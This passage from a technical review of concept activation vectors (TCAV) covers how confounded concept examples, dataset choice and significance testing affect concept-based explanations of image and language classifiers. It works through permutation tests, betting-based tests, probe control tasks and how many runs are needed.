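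The difference becomes shorter but keeps its direction, and scaling the CAV to length one removes the change in length. The same holds if a share $\varepsilon$ of the supposed concept examples are ordinary pictures. Noise affects a shorter difference more, so the analyst needs somewhat more examples. However, the calculation assumes that the mislabelled pictures are otherwise typical of their kind, and it fails if the concept examples share something besides the concept.

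The pictures of chief executives, whose CAV ranked pinstripes above other stripes, are probably a case of this kind. They came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and all their labels may well have been correct.

In the zebra classifier from the previous section, savannah can contaminate the CAV for stripes even if some of the striped pictures don't show it. The classifier's layer has one activation for stripes and one for savannah. Suppose that all the concept examples and none of the random examples have stripes, and that savannah appears in a share $p$ of the concept examples and a share $q$ of the random ones. Before scaling, the CAV is $(1, p - q)$. If three-quarters of the striped pictures show savannah and none of the random ones do, the scaled CAV is (0.8, 0.6), the contaminated vector that gave "striped" a score of 1.0 in a network that responds only to savannah.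 Collecting 3,000 pictures in the same proportions instead of 30 would produce the same vector.

A much smaller imbalance has the same effect on the score. If savannah appears in three of 60 striped pictures and in no random ones, the CAV is (1, 0.05) before scaling, and the sensitivity of the savannah network is about 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 for every zebra. This is small but positive, so the TCAV score is again 1.0. The network is an extreme case, because it ignores stripes and responds to savannah equally in every picture. Still, because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, a few untypical examples can decide the result when a network hardly uses a concept.

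One remedy is to remove the second property from the examples. To obtain a CAV for printed captions, Kim and colleagues kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels, so that the cab or cucumber behind it could not contribute. For colours, the examples can be patches of plain colour with some noise added. Pfau and colleagues also consider using the 100 pictures with the highest intensity in the red channel as a more natural set for "red". Because such a set might consist largely of fire engines, they require the same number of pictures from each class.

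Another remedy is to balance the second property instead of removing it. If savannah is as common among the random examples as among the striped ones, then $p - q = 0$ and the CAV no longer picks up savannah. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (Heidemann, 2023) applies a related idea to two concepts that often appear together. The method trains a separate model for each concept and adjusts the weight of pictures that contain only one of them. Initial results were promising, but the method needs such pictures to exist. Pfau and colleagues created them artificially for two experiments by changing only the contrast of tissue images and the texture of clothes. In most applications, it isn't possible to produce two versions of a picture that differ only in the concept.

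All these remedies require the analyst to know what the second property is. Sorting pictures by their similarity to the CAV, as Kim and colleagues did with the stripes, can help identify it. They also sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", and the top three all showed women wearing neckties. That is roughly what one would hope for, unlike the pinstripes. The check takes little effort, but it can only reveal properties that vary among the sorted pictures, and someone has to notice them.

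### The same concept from two datasets

If a concept appears alongside different things in different collections of pictures, the explanation may depend on which collection the analyst used. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with a network that sorts pictures into 365 types of scene. They explained the network twice, once with 19,733 labelled pictures from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal.

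The simplest of the three methods fits a formula that predicts the network's output from the concepts present in each picture. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", dogs were among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced together with Broden, names each neuron after the concept that best matches its activity. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly to some concept in both ADE20k and Pascal, about half received very different names from the two datasets (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). One neuron was named a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Responses to multiple concepts do not explain much of this difference, since only 7 of the 69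 neurons responded strongly to both concepts they were named after.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs of 32 concepts that appear in at least 1% of the pictures. They measured the quality of each CAV by its AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it. The AUC averaged 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal, so both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts well. Yet the ADE20k and Pascal CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.078 (0.087 in the accompanying table), or an angle of about 85 degrees. The cosine was 0.006 for "bag" and slightly negative for "rock".

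A possible reason is that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. A CAV for "bed" could therefore also represent sleeping dogs if it is trained on Pascal, or wardrobes if it is trained on ADE20k. The pictures without a bed differ too, because they also come from different collections.

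These results are a serious warning, but they do not show that TCAV scores depend on the dataset to the same degree. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors and did not report the scores for any class. Two vectors at a wide angle can still give directional derivatives of the same sign if both lie within 90 degrees of the gradient. The comparison also lacks a baseline, such as the cosine between two CAVs trained on separate halves of ADE20k. This matters because even CAVs with identical concept examples can have a cosine of only 0.40. A baseline near 0.08 would point to unstable fitting, while a much higher one would confirm that the difference between datasets is the cause.

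A further experiment does show that the choice of dataset limits what an explanation can capture. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the last layer of the scene network and trained the new layer to reproduce the old predictions, using pictures from only one of the two datasets. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. The layer had access to all the activations, so an explanation restricted to labelled concepts would be unlikely to do better.

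They advise taking the examples from a dataset that resembles the network's training data. Analysts then can't define concepts with any pictures they like, and the advice also conflicts with the remedies for a second property. Plain patches of colour contain no fire engines, but they look nothing like the photographs used to train the network. Natural pictures resemble the training data but include the objects that usually appear with the concept. Perhaps the best an analyst can do is to collect both kinds and trust the score only if the two sets give similar results, which doubles the work.

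### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore asked whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They fitted a linear classifier for each concept to the activations of a standard image network and compared performance on the concepts with performance on the classes. They used normalised average precision, which summarises what share of the pictures a classifier selects are correct, calculated as if every concept and class were equally rare.

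The classes had far higher median scores than the concepts: 37.5% for types of scene against 7.6% for Broden concepts, and 65.9% for bird species against 2.3% for bird attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues also took ten types of scene and looked at the five concepts that another explanation method ranked highest for each. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to recognise than their scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

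Koh and colleagues found that linear classifiers got only 9.3% of bird attributes wrong. This result differs so much from the figure of 2.3% largely because the measures are different. If a fifth of all birds have black wings, a classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly selects 10% of the other birds is right 88% of the time. If only one bird in 200 has black wings, as the normalisation for the bird dataset assumes, just under 4% of the birds the same classifier selects actually have them. A network that distinguishes 200 species has to avoid such false alarms, but a detector for a common attribute has less reason to, so the comparison is somewhat harsh on common concepts.

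An explanation can be correct even when its concepts are harder to learn than the class. Suppose a network decides whether a room is a bathroom by a majority vote of five independent detectors, for objects such as a toilet and a shower, and each detector is right 70% of the time. The vote is right 84% of the time, so every concept is harder to recognise than the class, but the explanation by those concepts is exactly correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation. A concept that the network barely recognises is still a poor candidate for TCAV, because its CAV will be unreliable, which is reason enough to check the accuracy before reporting a score.

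### How many concepts people can handle

The number of concepts determines the labour, so it helps to know how many are useful to the reader of an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw pictures of scenes and marked which concepts on a list were present. The software used their answers to compute a score for each of four possible classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of a list.

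| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Network's class predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last row shows how often the highest-scoring class was correct. The pictures were chosen so that marking every concept correctly would always give the right class. The shortfall from 100% is therefore entirely due to mistakes in recognising concepts. The advantage of 4.8 percentage points over example pictures could easily be due to chance, given standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points and only 25 people in each group.

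Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the network's predictions each explained correctly. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore set an upper limit of 32 concepts, though they acknowledge that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations. The limit reflects lay people's preferences among the sizes offered, which included nothing between 32 and 64, and recognition had already declined between 8 and 16 concepts. The bird model's 112 attributes are far more than most of these participants wanted to read.

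Annotators also mark which concepts are present, so the participants' times give a rough idea of the cost of labelling. Participants needed between 1.4 and 2.2 seconds per concept, including the time for choosing a class. At that speed, the 1,320,256 bird labels would take 530 to 800 hours, or $6,400 to $9,600 at the $12 an hour that the participants earned. The 6,720 judgements for TCAV would take three or four hours, not counting the search for suitable pictures. Both estimates are probably too low, because people who overlook 28% to 43% of the concepts are not reliable annotators, and having several people check every label multiplies the cost. The knee x-rays would take 150 to 220 hours at the same speed, but a specialist would have to label them, and a radiologist probably could not judge a bone spur in two seconds.

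## Testing a concept against random concepts

Even with good examples, the TCAV score for a concept such as "striped" has to be compared with the scores for random concepts before an analyst can interpret it. Random pictures also yield a CAV and a score, and a set of sixty arbitrary photographs might score 0.35 or 0.7.

### The t-test and its variants

Kim and colleagues typically carry out 500 runs per concept, because a meaningful concept should score consistently, and apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. If $n$ runs have a mean score of $\bar{T}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the test statistic is

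$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}} .$$

The denominator is the standard error, which measures how far the mean of $n$ runs typically lies from the mean of infinitely many runs. A $t$ far from zero in either direction gives a small p-value. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value cut-off by the number of hypotheses $m$. They use $m = 2$, so a cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

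Random concepts score 0.5 on average because the analyst draws both sets of pictures in the same way, so either could serve as the "concept". Swapping the two turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, as in relative TCAV. The null hypothesis for "striped" is that this particular set of striped pictures would also average exactly 0.5 if it were tested against endless new draws of random pictures.

In a common variant, the analyst measures the random average instead of assuming it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) train 30 CAVs on the same concept examples, each with a different random set, and train other CAVs to separate one random set from another. They compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both groups have the same spread, and accept the concept if the p-value is below 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the concept and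 the random concepts have the same mean score. Since the random mean is often very close to 0.5, this is almost the same null hypothesis in practice as that of a test that assumes a mean of 0.5. One weakness is that runs that share a random set are not independent. Thirty random sets form 435 pairs, but each set appears in 29 of them.

Measuring the random average is more useful when the concept examples are unusual pictures. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) look for concepts in photographs of industrial parts. They criticise an earlier algorithm, ACE, which cuts fragments out of pictures, enlarges them and tests them against complete pictures. Such a test may detect the enlargement rather than the content, so their own random examples are fragments of the same size, prepared in the same way as the concept examples.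 For the same purpose, *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) instead fits 50 random CAVs per layer to skin images with randomly assigned labels.

The test in the Captum tutorial is too lenient. It compares the scores for "striped" with the scores for the random pictures in the same runs, but the random score in each run is one minus the striped score (0.02 and 0.98, for example, in the tutorial's output). The test therefore treats the eight scores from four runs as independent when only four are. This multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt{2}$ and, if the scores follow a bell curve, raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 18%. The error is harmless for stripes and zebras, where the scores are close to 1, but it could mislead someone who reuses the code for a weaker concept.

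### How repetition produces significance

A concept with a mean score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.10 can pass or fail the test depending on how many times the analyst repeats the run.

| Runs | t | p-value | Random concepts that would pass at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 44% |
| 30 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 67% |
| 500 | 6.7 | below 0.000000001 | 92% |

The concept is equally weak in all three rows, but it counts as significant from about 60 runs onwards. A t-test should behave this way, because the standard error shrinks as $n$ grows and any true difference from 0.5 eventually becomes detectable. However, random concepts also have true differences from 0.5, so they too become significant with enough runs.

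All the runs for a concept use the same concept examples, so repeating the test averages out the variation from drawing random examples but not from collecting concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues treat both as sources of randomness in the CAV. In Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis, which holds the concept examples fixed, the CAV approaches a limiting direction as the number of random examples grows. For a random concept, that direction depends on which pictures are in the concept set, and its score need not be exactly 0.5.

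The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often this matters. The estimate assumes that the two sets of pictures are equally large and that their effects on the score add up. By symmetry, the choice of concept examples then causes as much variation as the choice of random examples, so the long-run means of random concepts have a standard deviation of 0.10 around 0.5. Their $t$ values are $\sqrt{n+1}$ times as spread out as the test assumes, or about 22 times with 500 runs. Real scores will not follow this model exactly, but it shows that a test with a nominal error rate of 2.5% can pass most random concepts.

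Welch's test is less extreme but has the same flaw. Under the same assumptions and with a cut-off of 0.01, roughly 40% of random concepts would pass with 30 runs in each group, and 84% would pass with 500.

A significant t-test therefore shows that the mean score differs from 0.5, but the analyst usually wants to know whether the score lies outside the null distribution. A score of 0.53 clearly lies within it, since in the model, 76% of random concepts have long-run means at least as far from 0.5.

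*Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (2021) may contain a real example. It reports only concepts whose scores differ significantly from those of random CAVs, for which it used 100 datasets. One of these concepts has a supposedly very high score of 0.49 for patients with a previous heart attack. If the random concepts averaged about 0.5, the difference was statistically significant but negligibly small.

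The two questions can have opposite answers at layers with no non-linear step after them. Nicolson and colleagues explain that the gradient there is the same for every input, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and each run scores exactly 0 or 1. Half of all random concepts score 1 in any given run. Yet if the striped pictures are similar enough to produce much the same CAV every time, all 500 runs may score 1, and $t$ is infinite. Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers. Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested their concepts at the dense layer before the final softmax, which converts class scores into probabilities. If no non-linear step comes between that layer and the class scores, their score of 1.0 for cracks in concrete is weaker evidence than it seems.

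### Shuffling the labels

Pfau and colleagues compare a concept directly with the null distribution. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and records the change in the predicted probability of the class. The score $S$ is the share of the class's inputs for which the probability does not fall, minus 0.5. A permutation test then replaces the t-test:

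1. Compute $S$ for the real concept.
2. Shuffle the labels that mark which pictures are concept examples, fit a CAV to the shuffled labels, and compute its score.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 500.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from zero as $S$.

The null hypothesis is that the labels make no difference. Unlike repeated runs with fixed concept examples, shuffling the labels also varies which pictures count as concept examples, so the null distribution includes that source of random variation.

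The invented network with two activations is small enough that we can check every possible shuffle. Its TCAV score of 0.8 came from three striped and three random pictures, and there are 20 ways to choose three of the six as the "concept". If we recompute the CAV and the signs of the five zebra sensitivities for each choice, ten choices score 0.8 or 0.2, and the other ten score 0.6 or 0.4. Half of the choices are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one, so the p-value is 0.5. The score of 0.8 is therefore no evidence that stripes matter, even though a straight line separates the striped pictures perfectly from the random ones. Six pictures are too few to provide such evidence. Swapping the striped and random pictures gives a score equally far from 0.5, so at least 2 of the 20 choices always count towards the p-value, which cannot fall below 0.1.

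With more pictures, an analyst can only sample the possible shuffles. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses the p-value $(r+1)/(R+1)$ for one-sided tests, where $R$ is the number of shuffles sampled and $r$ is the number whose score is at least as large as the observed one. Adding 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities. Pfau and colleagues' formula leaves out the 1, so it can give a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles justifies.

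Pfau and colleagues also reduce computing time by stopping the test once a significant result has become impossible. For a network that RCAV and TCAV both test with 500 repetitions, they report a speed-up of 250 times in the best case and four times on average. The best case would be explained by a cut-off of about 0.003 after correction. If the first two shuffled scores match or exceed the real one, the p-value is at least 2/500 = 0.004, so the test can stop after two permutations instead of 500. This saves time only for concepts that fail, since a significant result still requires all 500.

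### Negative controls without ground truth

To measure false positives, Pfau and colleagues chose concepts that should not affect a class. They tested colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark" on GoogLeNet, a standard image network. TCAV's t-test gave a significant result in every case, both before and after correction for multiple testing. RCAV's false positive rate was 5% for colours and 13% for textures before correction, and 0% for both afterwards.

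The permutation test accounts for only part of this difference. Pfau and colleagues combined each way of measuring sensitivity with three tests, using the shark textures and applying no correction. One of the tests compares the concept with random directions in activation space.

| Test | RCAV sensitivity | TCAV sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
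| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Replacing the t-test in TCAV with a permutation test would still have left a false positive rate of 60%, so the way RCAV measures sensitivity also helps. The percentages seem to come from only 15 tests (three textures at five layers), since 2, 6, 9, 12 and 14 out of 15 are 13%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 93%. Even if the tests are independent, finding no false positives in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

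A more serious objection is that Pfau and colleagues chose these controls by intuition and, as they acknowledge, do not know whether the network uses colour for aprons or texture for sharks. It may well do so, since sharks have smooth grey skin and a network could sensibly lower the shark score when it detects stripes. A two-sided test would be right to report that effect. Some of the "false" positives may therefore be correct, and some of RCAV's negative results may be misses. The 100% rate is still suspicious, because a test that finds everything significant cannot help anyone choose between concepts. The controls are weaker evidence that RCAV's 0% rate is an improvement.

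Several alternatives don't rely on intuition. Pfau and colleagues mention testing an untrained network, which cannot have learned any concept, but its CAVs are often less accurate, and the error rate may not apply to trained networks. Yang and Kim, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), insert objects into pictures of scenes and compare a network trained to recognise the objects with one trained to recognise the scenes. "Dog" should matter more to the first network. Nicolson and colleagues generate pictures of shapes with known colours and textures and define the classes by combinations of these properties. A network that classifies 99.98% of new pictures correctly must be able to distinguish the properties.

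The simplest control is a random concept. An analyst can run the whole procedure on a hundred fresh sets of random pictures and count the significant results. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) does something similar for parts of an image network that may respond to animals. To estimate the false positive rate, it compares two groups of pictures without animals over 100 trials, with 10,000 permutations in each trial. This check does not show how often a test misses real effects, but it would have revealed the problem with using 500 runs.

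### Twenty concepts, ten layers and ten classes

Testing 20 concepts at 10 layers for 10 classes requires 2,000 tests. If none of the concepts matters, a cut-off of 0.05 produces 100 significant results on average, and the cut-off of 0.025 that Kim and colleagues use produces 50.

To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, the Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025. With $R$ permutations, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$, so each test needs at least 40,000 permutations to get below the cut-off. The same shuffled CAV can serve all ten classes, but the analysis still requires 20 × 10 × 40,000 = 8 million CAVs. With only 500 permutations, a result can get below the corrected cut-off only if there are at most 25 tests. Pfau and colleagues note that the worst-case computing time grows with the square of the number of layers, because more layers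 mean both more tests and more permutations per test.

A t-test can produce arbitrarily small p-values from a few runs, but only by assuming that the scores are normally distributed, even far into the tails. Pfau and colleagues found that their null distribution was not normal and that the t-test underestimated its variance.

*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* uses two less strict corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni cut-off, divides 0.05 by one fewer test for each subsequent p-value, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. This hardly helps here, since the cut-off after 200 significant results is still 0.05/1,800, or about 0.000028. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value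 is at most $k \times 0.05/2{,}000$. If 200 results qualify, the cut-off is 0.005, and 199 permutations per test are enough to produce a p-value that low. About ten of the 200 results may then be false. That seems acceptable for an exploratory search, but not for an audit in which a single finding could lead to a product's withdrawal.

Averaging only the significant results can undermine these corrections. Yang and Kim compute a score for each block of a network and average only the layers that pass a t-test at the 0.01 level. Layers pass partly because their scores are extreme by chance, so the average exaggerates the effect. Averaging over layers chosen in advance would avoid this.

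### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, replace p-values with a betting game, in which a bettor with an initial wealth of 1 bets against the null hypothesis. For each picture, they record the class score $\hat{Y}$ and the amount of a concept, $Z_j$, which is the dot product of the activations with the concept's vector. They test three null hypotheses:

- Global: the class score is statistically independent of the concept.
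- Global conditional: the class score is independent of the concept once the amounts of all the other listed concepts are known.
- Local: for one particular picture, fixing the amount of the concept in addition to some of the others does not change the distribution of the class score.

Each round of the global test uses two new pictures. Suppose one has a high zebra score and a lot of "striped", and the other has little of either. The test swaps their amounts of "striped" to create two artificial combinations of class score and concept. A function learned from earlier rounds gives higher values to combinations that are typical of the real data. The payoff $\kappa_t$ compares the values of the real and swapped combinations, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. If class score and concept are independent, swapping makes no difference on average, so the expected payoff is zero. If they are related,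 the real combinations tend to get higher values, so the payoff tends to be positive.

The bettor stakes a fraction $v_t$ of the current wealth on each round, so the wealth changes according to

$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t), \qquad K_0 = 1 .$$

The test rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. This keeps the false positive rate at or below $\alpha$ because the game is fair under the null hypothesis, so the expected wealth remains 1. If a bettor who stops at 20 had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the expected wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. The analyst may therefore check after every round and stop at any time. Checking an ordinary t-test repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result would increase the false positive rate.

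If half the wealth is bet each round and the payoff is always 0.4, the wealth grows by 20% per round and passes 20 after 17 rounds, or 34 pictures. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 rounds. Real payoffs vary and are sometimes negative, but stronger relationships generally lead to faster rejection. Teneggi and Sulam rank the concepts by how quickly the test rejects, although they have not proved a guarantee on the number of rounds.

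The method also remains practical for many tests. To control the false discovery rate among $m$ tests, the first concept must reach a wealth of $m/\alpha$, the second $m/(2\alpha)$, the third $m/(3\alpha)$, and so on. For 2,000 tests at $\alpha = 0.05$, the first threshold is 40,000. At 20% growth per round, reaching it takes 59 rounds, compared with 17 for a single test. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the threshold, whereas the minimum number of permutations rises from 19 for a single test to about 40,000. The false discovery rate is controlled however the tests depend on one another, which is helpful because neighbouring layers tend to give similar results.

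Teneggi and Sulam checked the tests on a network that counts coloured digits in generated pictures. By design, the number of red threes was unrelated to the numbers of blue twos and purple sevens. In 100 repetitions, the global test's false positive rate stayed within the set limit for both. The conditional test ranked concepts less reliably, and with only 100 pictures it placed the irrelevant blue twos above the relevant green fives. When the conditional test used a linear measure of the difference between distributions, it almost never rejected the null hypothesis, even when there was a true effect.

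The results on photographs of animals are harder to interpret. For each of ten species, Teneggi and Sulam tested ten attributes that the species usually has and ten that it lacks. On average, the ten highest-ranked attributes included 6.5 that the species has in the global test and 5.7 in the conditional test. A random ranking would average 5 in either test. These figures are not an exact measure of errors, because a network may also use the absence of an attribute to recognize a species.

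Testing by betting cannot simply replace random concepts, because its null hypothesis is different. Even a meaningless vector has a dot product with the activations of every picture. The class score depends on the same activations, so it will often be related to that dot product, and rejecting the null hypothesis does not show that the vector stands for stripes. The class score can also be related to stripes when the sensitivity to stripes is zero, as in the classifier that recognises zebras by the savannah. The conditional test can correct for this, but only if savannah is on the concept list.

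The conditional test also needs plausible values for one concept given all the others, and the analyst normally has to estimate their distribution. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, warn that existing sequential tests typically assume this distribution is known exactly and can produce too many false positives when it is not. Their test greatly reduces the excess false positives in simulations and fairness tasks, but they note that controlling false positives in such tests is impossible in general without further assumptions.

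### Control tasks for text

Researchers who study language models face a related problem with probes, classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe may achieve high accuracy just by memorising each word's usual part of speech, such as verb for "walk". Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes comparing the probe with one trained on a control task. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the researcher randomly assigns a part of speech to each word in the vocabulary and labels every occurrence of the word with it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than larger probes with similar accuracy.

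Memorising is possible because the same words occur in both the training and test data. Pictures rarely recur, so a CAV fitted to random labels should classify new pictures correctly only about half the time. In TCAV, then, high accuracy on held-out pictures is already evidence that the classifier relies on a real difference between the two sets, though not necessarily the intended one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because they make "love" always a noun or always a verb, whereas in real language it can be either. The best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on the real one. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite.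 The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since activations that identify each word clearly also make the random labels easier to learn.

Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations. The more useful recent versions change what the shuffling preserves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning help the model recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis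 beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another.

The same restriction would suit TCAV when an analyst suspects that a particular second property, such as a savannah background, explains a high score for "striped". Shuffling the "striped" labels separately among pictures with and without savannah gives each random concept the same share of savannah pictures as the real one, so the background alone can no longer make the real concept's score stand out.

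## How many runs are needed and what they cost to compute

Kim and colleagues repeat TCAV 500 times for each concept, Nicolson and colleagues 30 times, and the Captum tutorial four times. An analyst needs more runs when the TCAV score varies more from run to run, but how many are practical depends on how long it takes to fit a CAV.

### How quickly the CAV settles

Wenkmann and Garreau fit a CAV many times, keeping the concept examples fixed and drawing new random examples each time. They measure how much the CAV varies by summing the variances of its entries. For CAVs from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, they prove that this total falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random examples grows.

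The proof makes four assumptions. The random examples must surround the mean of the concept examples, with some lying beyond it in every direction. Very large activations must be rare. The classifier's constant term must behave regularly as the two sets become more unequal in size. Finally, the CAV must approach a fixed limit. This last assumption already contains part of the conclusion, and the proof adds how fast the CAV approaches that limit. The proof describes what happens as $N$ grows to infinity, but real runs use tens or hundreds of random examples, so the experiments matter at least as much.

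In the experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each value and repeated everything ten times. They used photographs, census records, film reviews, and pictures paired with text, with networks that included the 1.7-billion-parameter language model SmolLM2. To summarise many of the results they fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the variance that remains however many random examples one adds. The curves for textures at one layer of ResNet50 show that the fitting method makes a large difference:

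| Method of fitting the CAV | $a$ | $b$ | Variance at $N = 30$ | Variance at $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 3.01 | 0.488 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71 | 0.0999 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Subtracting means | 7.24 | 0.0106 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

A strict $1/N$ law would reduce the variance by 90% between the last two columns. The actual reduction is 86% for subtracting means, 65% for logistic regression and only 15% for the SVM. The SVM, the default in the original TCAV software, is therefore an exception to the $1/N$ decline that Wenkmann and Garreau call universal. This is probably because the software fits the SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which adds noise by going through the examples in random order.

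For vectors of length one, the total variance equals one minus the average cosine between two of them. If the curves were computed from such vectors, the average cosine at $N = 60$ is 0.46 for the SVM and 0.87 for subtracted means, fairly close to the 0.40 and 0.82 that Schmalwasser and colleagues measured.

### Why the TCAV score can keep changing

The sensitivity of an input is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, although one would expect it to fall in the same way.

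They attribute this largely to inputs with a sensitivity close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can turn such an input from a "yes" into a "no", as replacing one random picture did for the second zebra in the invented network.

Adding more zebra pictures does not eliminate the variation in the score between runs, because all the sensitivities in a run use the same CAV. Suppose that 10 of 50 zebra pictures are borderline and that each has an even chance of counting as positive. If their signs changed independently, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the ten pictures have similar gradients, an error in the CAV shifts all their sensitivities in the same direction, and the standard deviation is 0.10. The standard deviation is still 0.10 with 100 borderline pictures out of 500.

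This explains a permanent plateau only if the sensitivity to the limiting CAV is exactly zero. Suppose an input has a true sensitivity of 0.01 and the standard deviation of the estimate is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. The estimate has the wrong sign 46% of the time with 100 random examples, 16% of the time with 10,000, and almost never with a million. A plateau between 10 and 300 random examples may therefore be a very slow decline.

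The fitting method also seems to contribute. For a film-review classifier based on the language model BERT, the variance of the score at one layer levelled off at 0.0226 with logistic regression. When the CAV was computed by subtracting means instead, the fitted plateau was practically zero (0.000000016). Both methods were applied to the same network, so borderline reviews alone are unlikely to explain the difference. If some randomness remains in the CAV, some must also remain in the score.

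### Choosing the number of runs

If one run has a score variance of $a/N + b$, the average of $s$ independent runs has a variance of $(a/N + b)/s$. When the analyst divides a fixed supply of $R$ random examples equally among the runs, $N = R/s$ and the variance becomes

$$\frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s} .$$

The first term depends only on the total number of random examples, while the second falls with every additional run. Splitting the examples among more runs therefore makes the average more stable if there is a plateau, and makes no difference if $b$ is zero. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this benefit by dividing 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs. They advise anyone who needs a stable score to average several runs of modest size. Anyone who needs a stable CAV, for example to steer a network's output, should subtract means and use as many random examples as possible.

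They do not say how many runs are enough, but we can estimate this from their curves. The next table shows the standard deviation of single-run scores and the number of runs needed to reduce the standard error of the average score to 0.02.

| Network and method | One run, $N = 30$ | Runs needed | One run, $N = 300$ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, SVM | 0.060 | 10 | 0.056 | 8 |
| ResNet50, logistic regression | 0.052 | 7 | 0.038 | 4 |
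| ResNet50, subtracting means | 0.042 | 5 | 0.022 | 2 |
| BERT, logistic regression | 0.18 | 84 | 0.15 | 60 |
| BERT, subtracting means | 0.12 | 38 | 0.039 | 4 |

The two BERT rows show how the plateau affects the total number of random examples needed. With subtracted means, 38 runs of 30 random examples use 1,140 in total and 4 runs of 300 use 1,200, so the analyst can choose either. With logistic regression, runs of 30 need 2,520 random examples in total and runs of 300 need 18,000.

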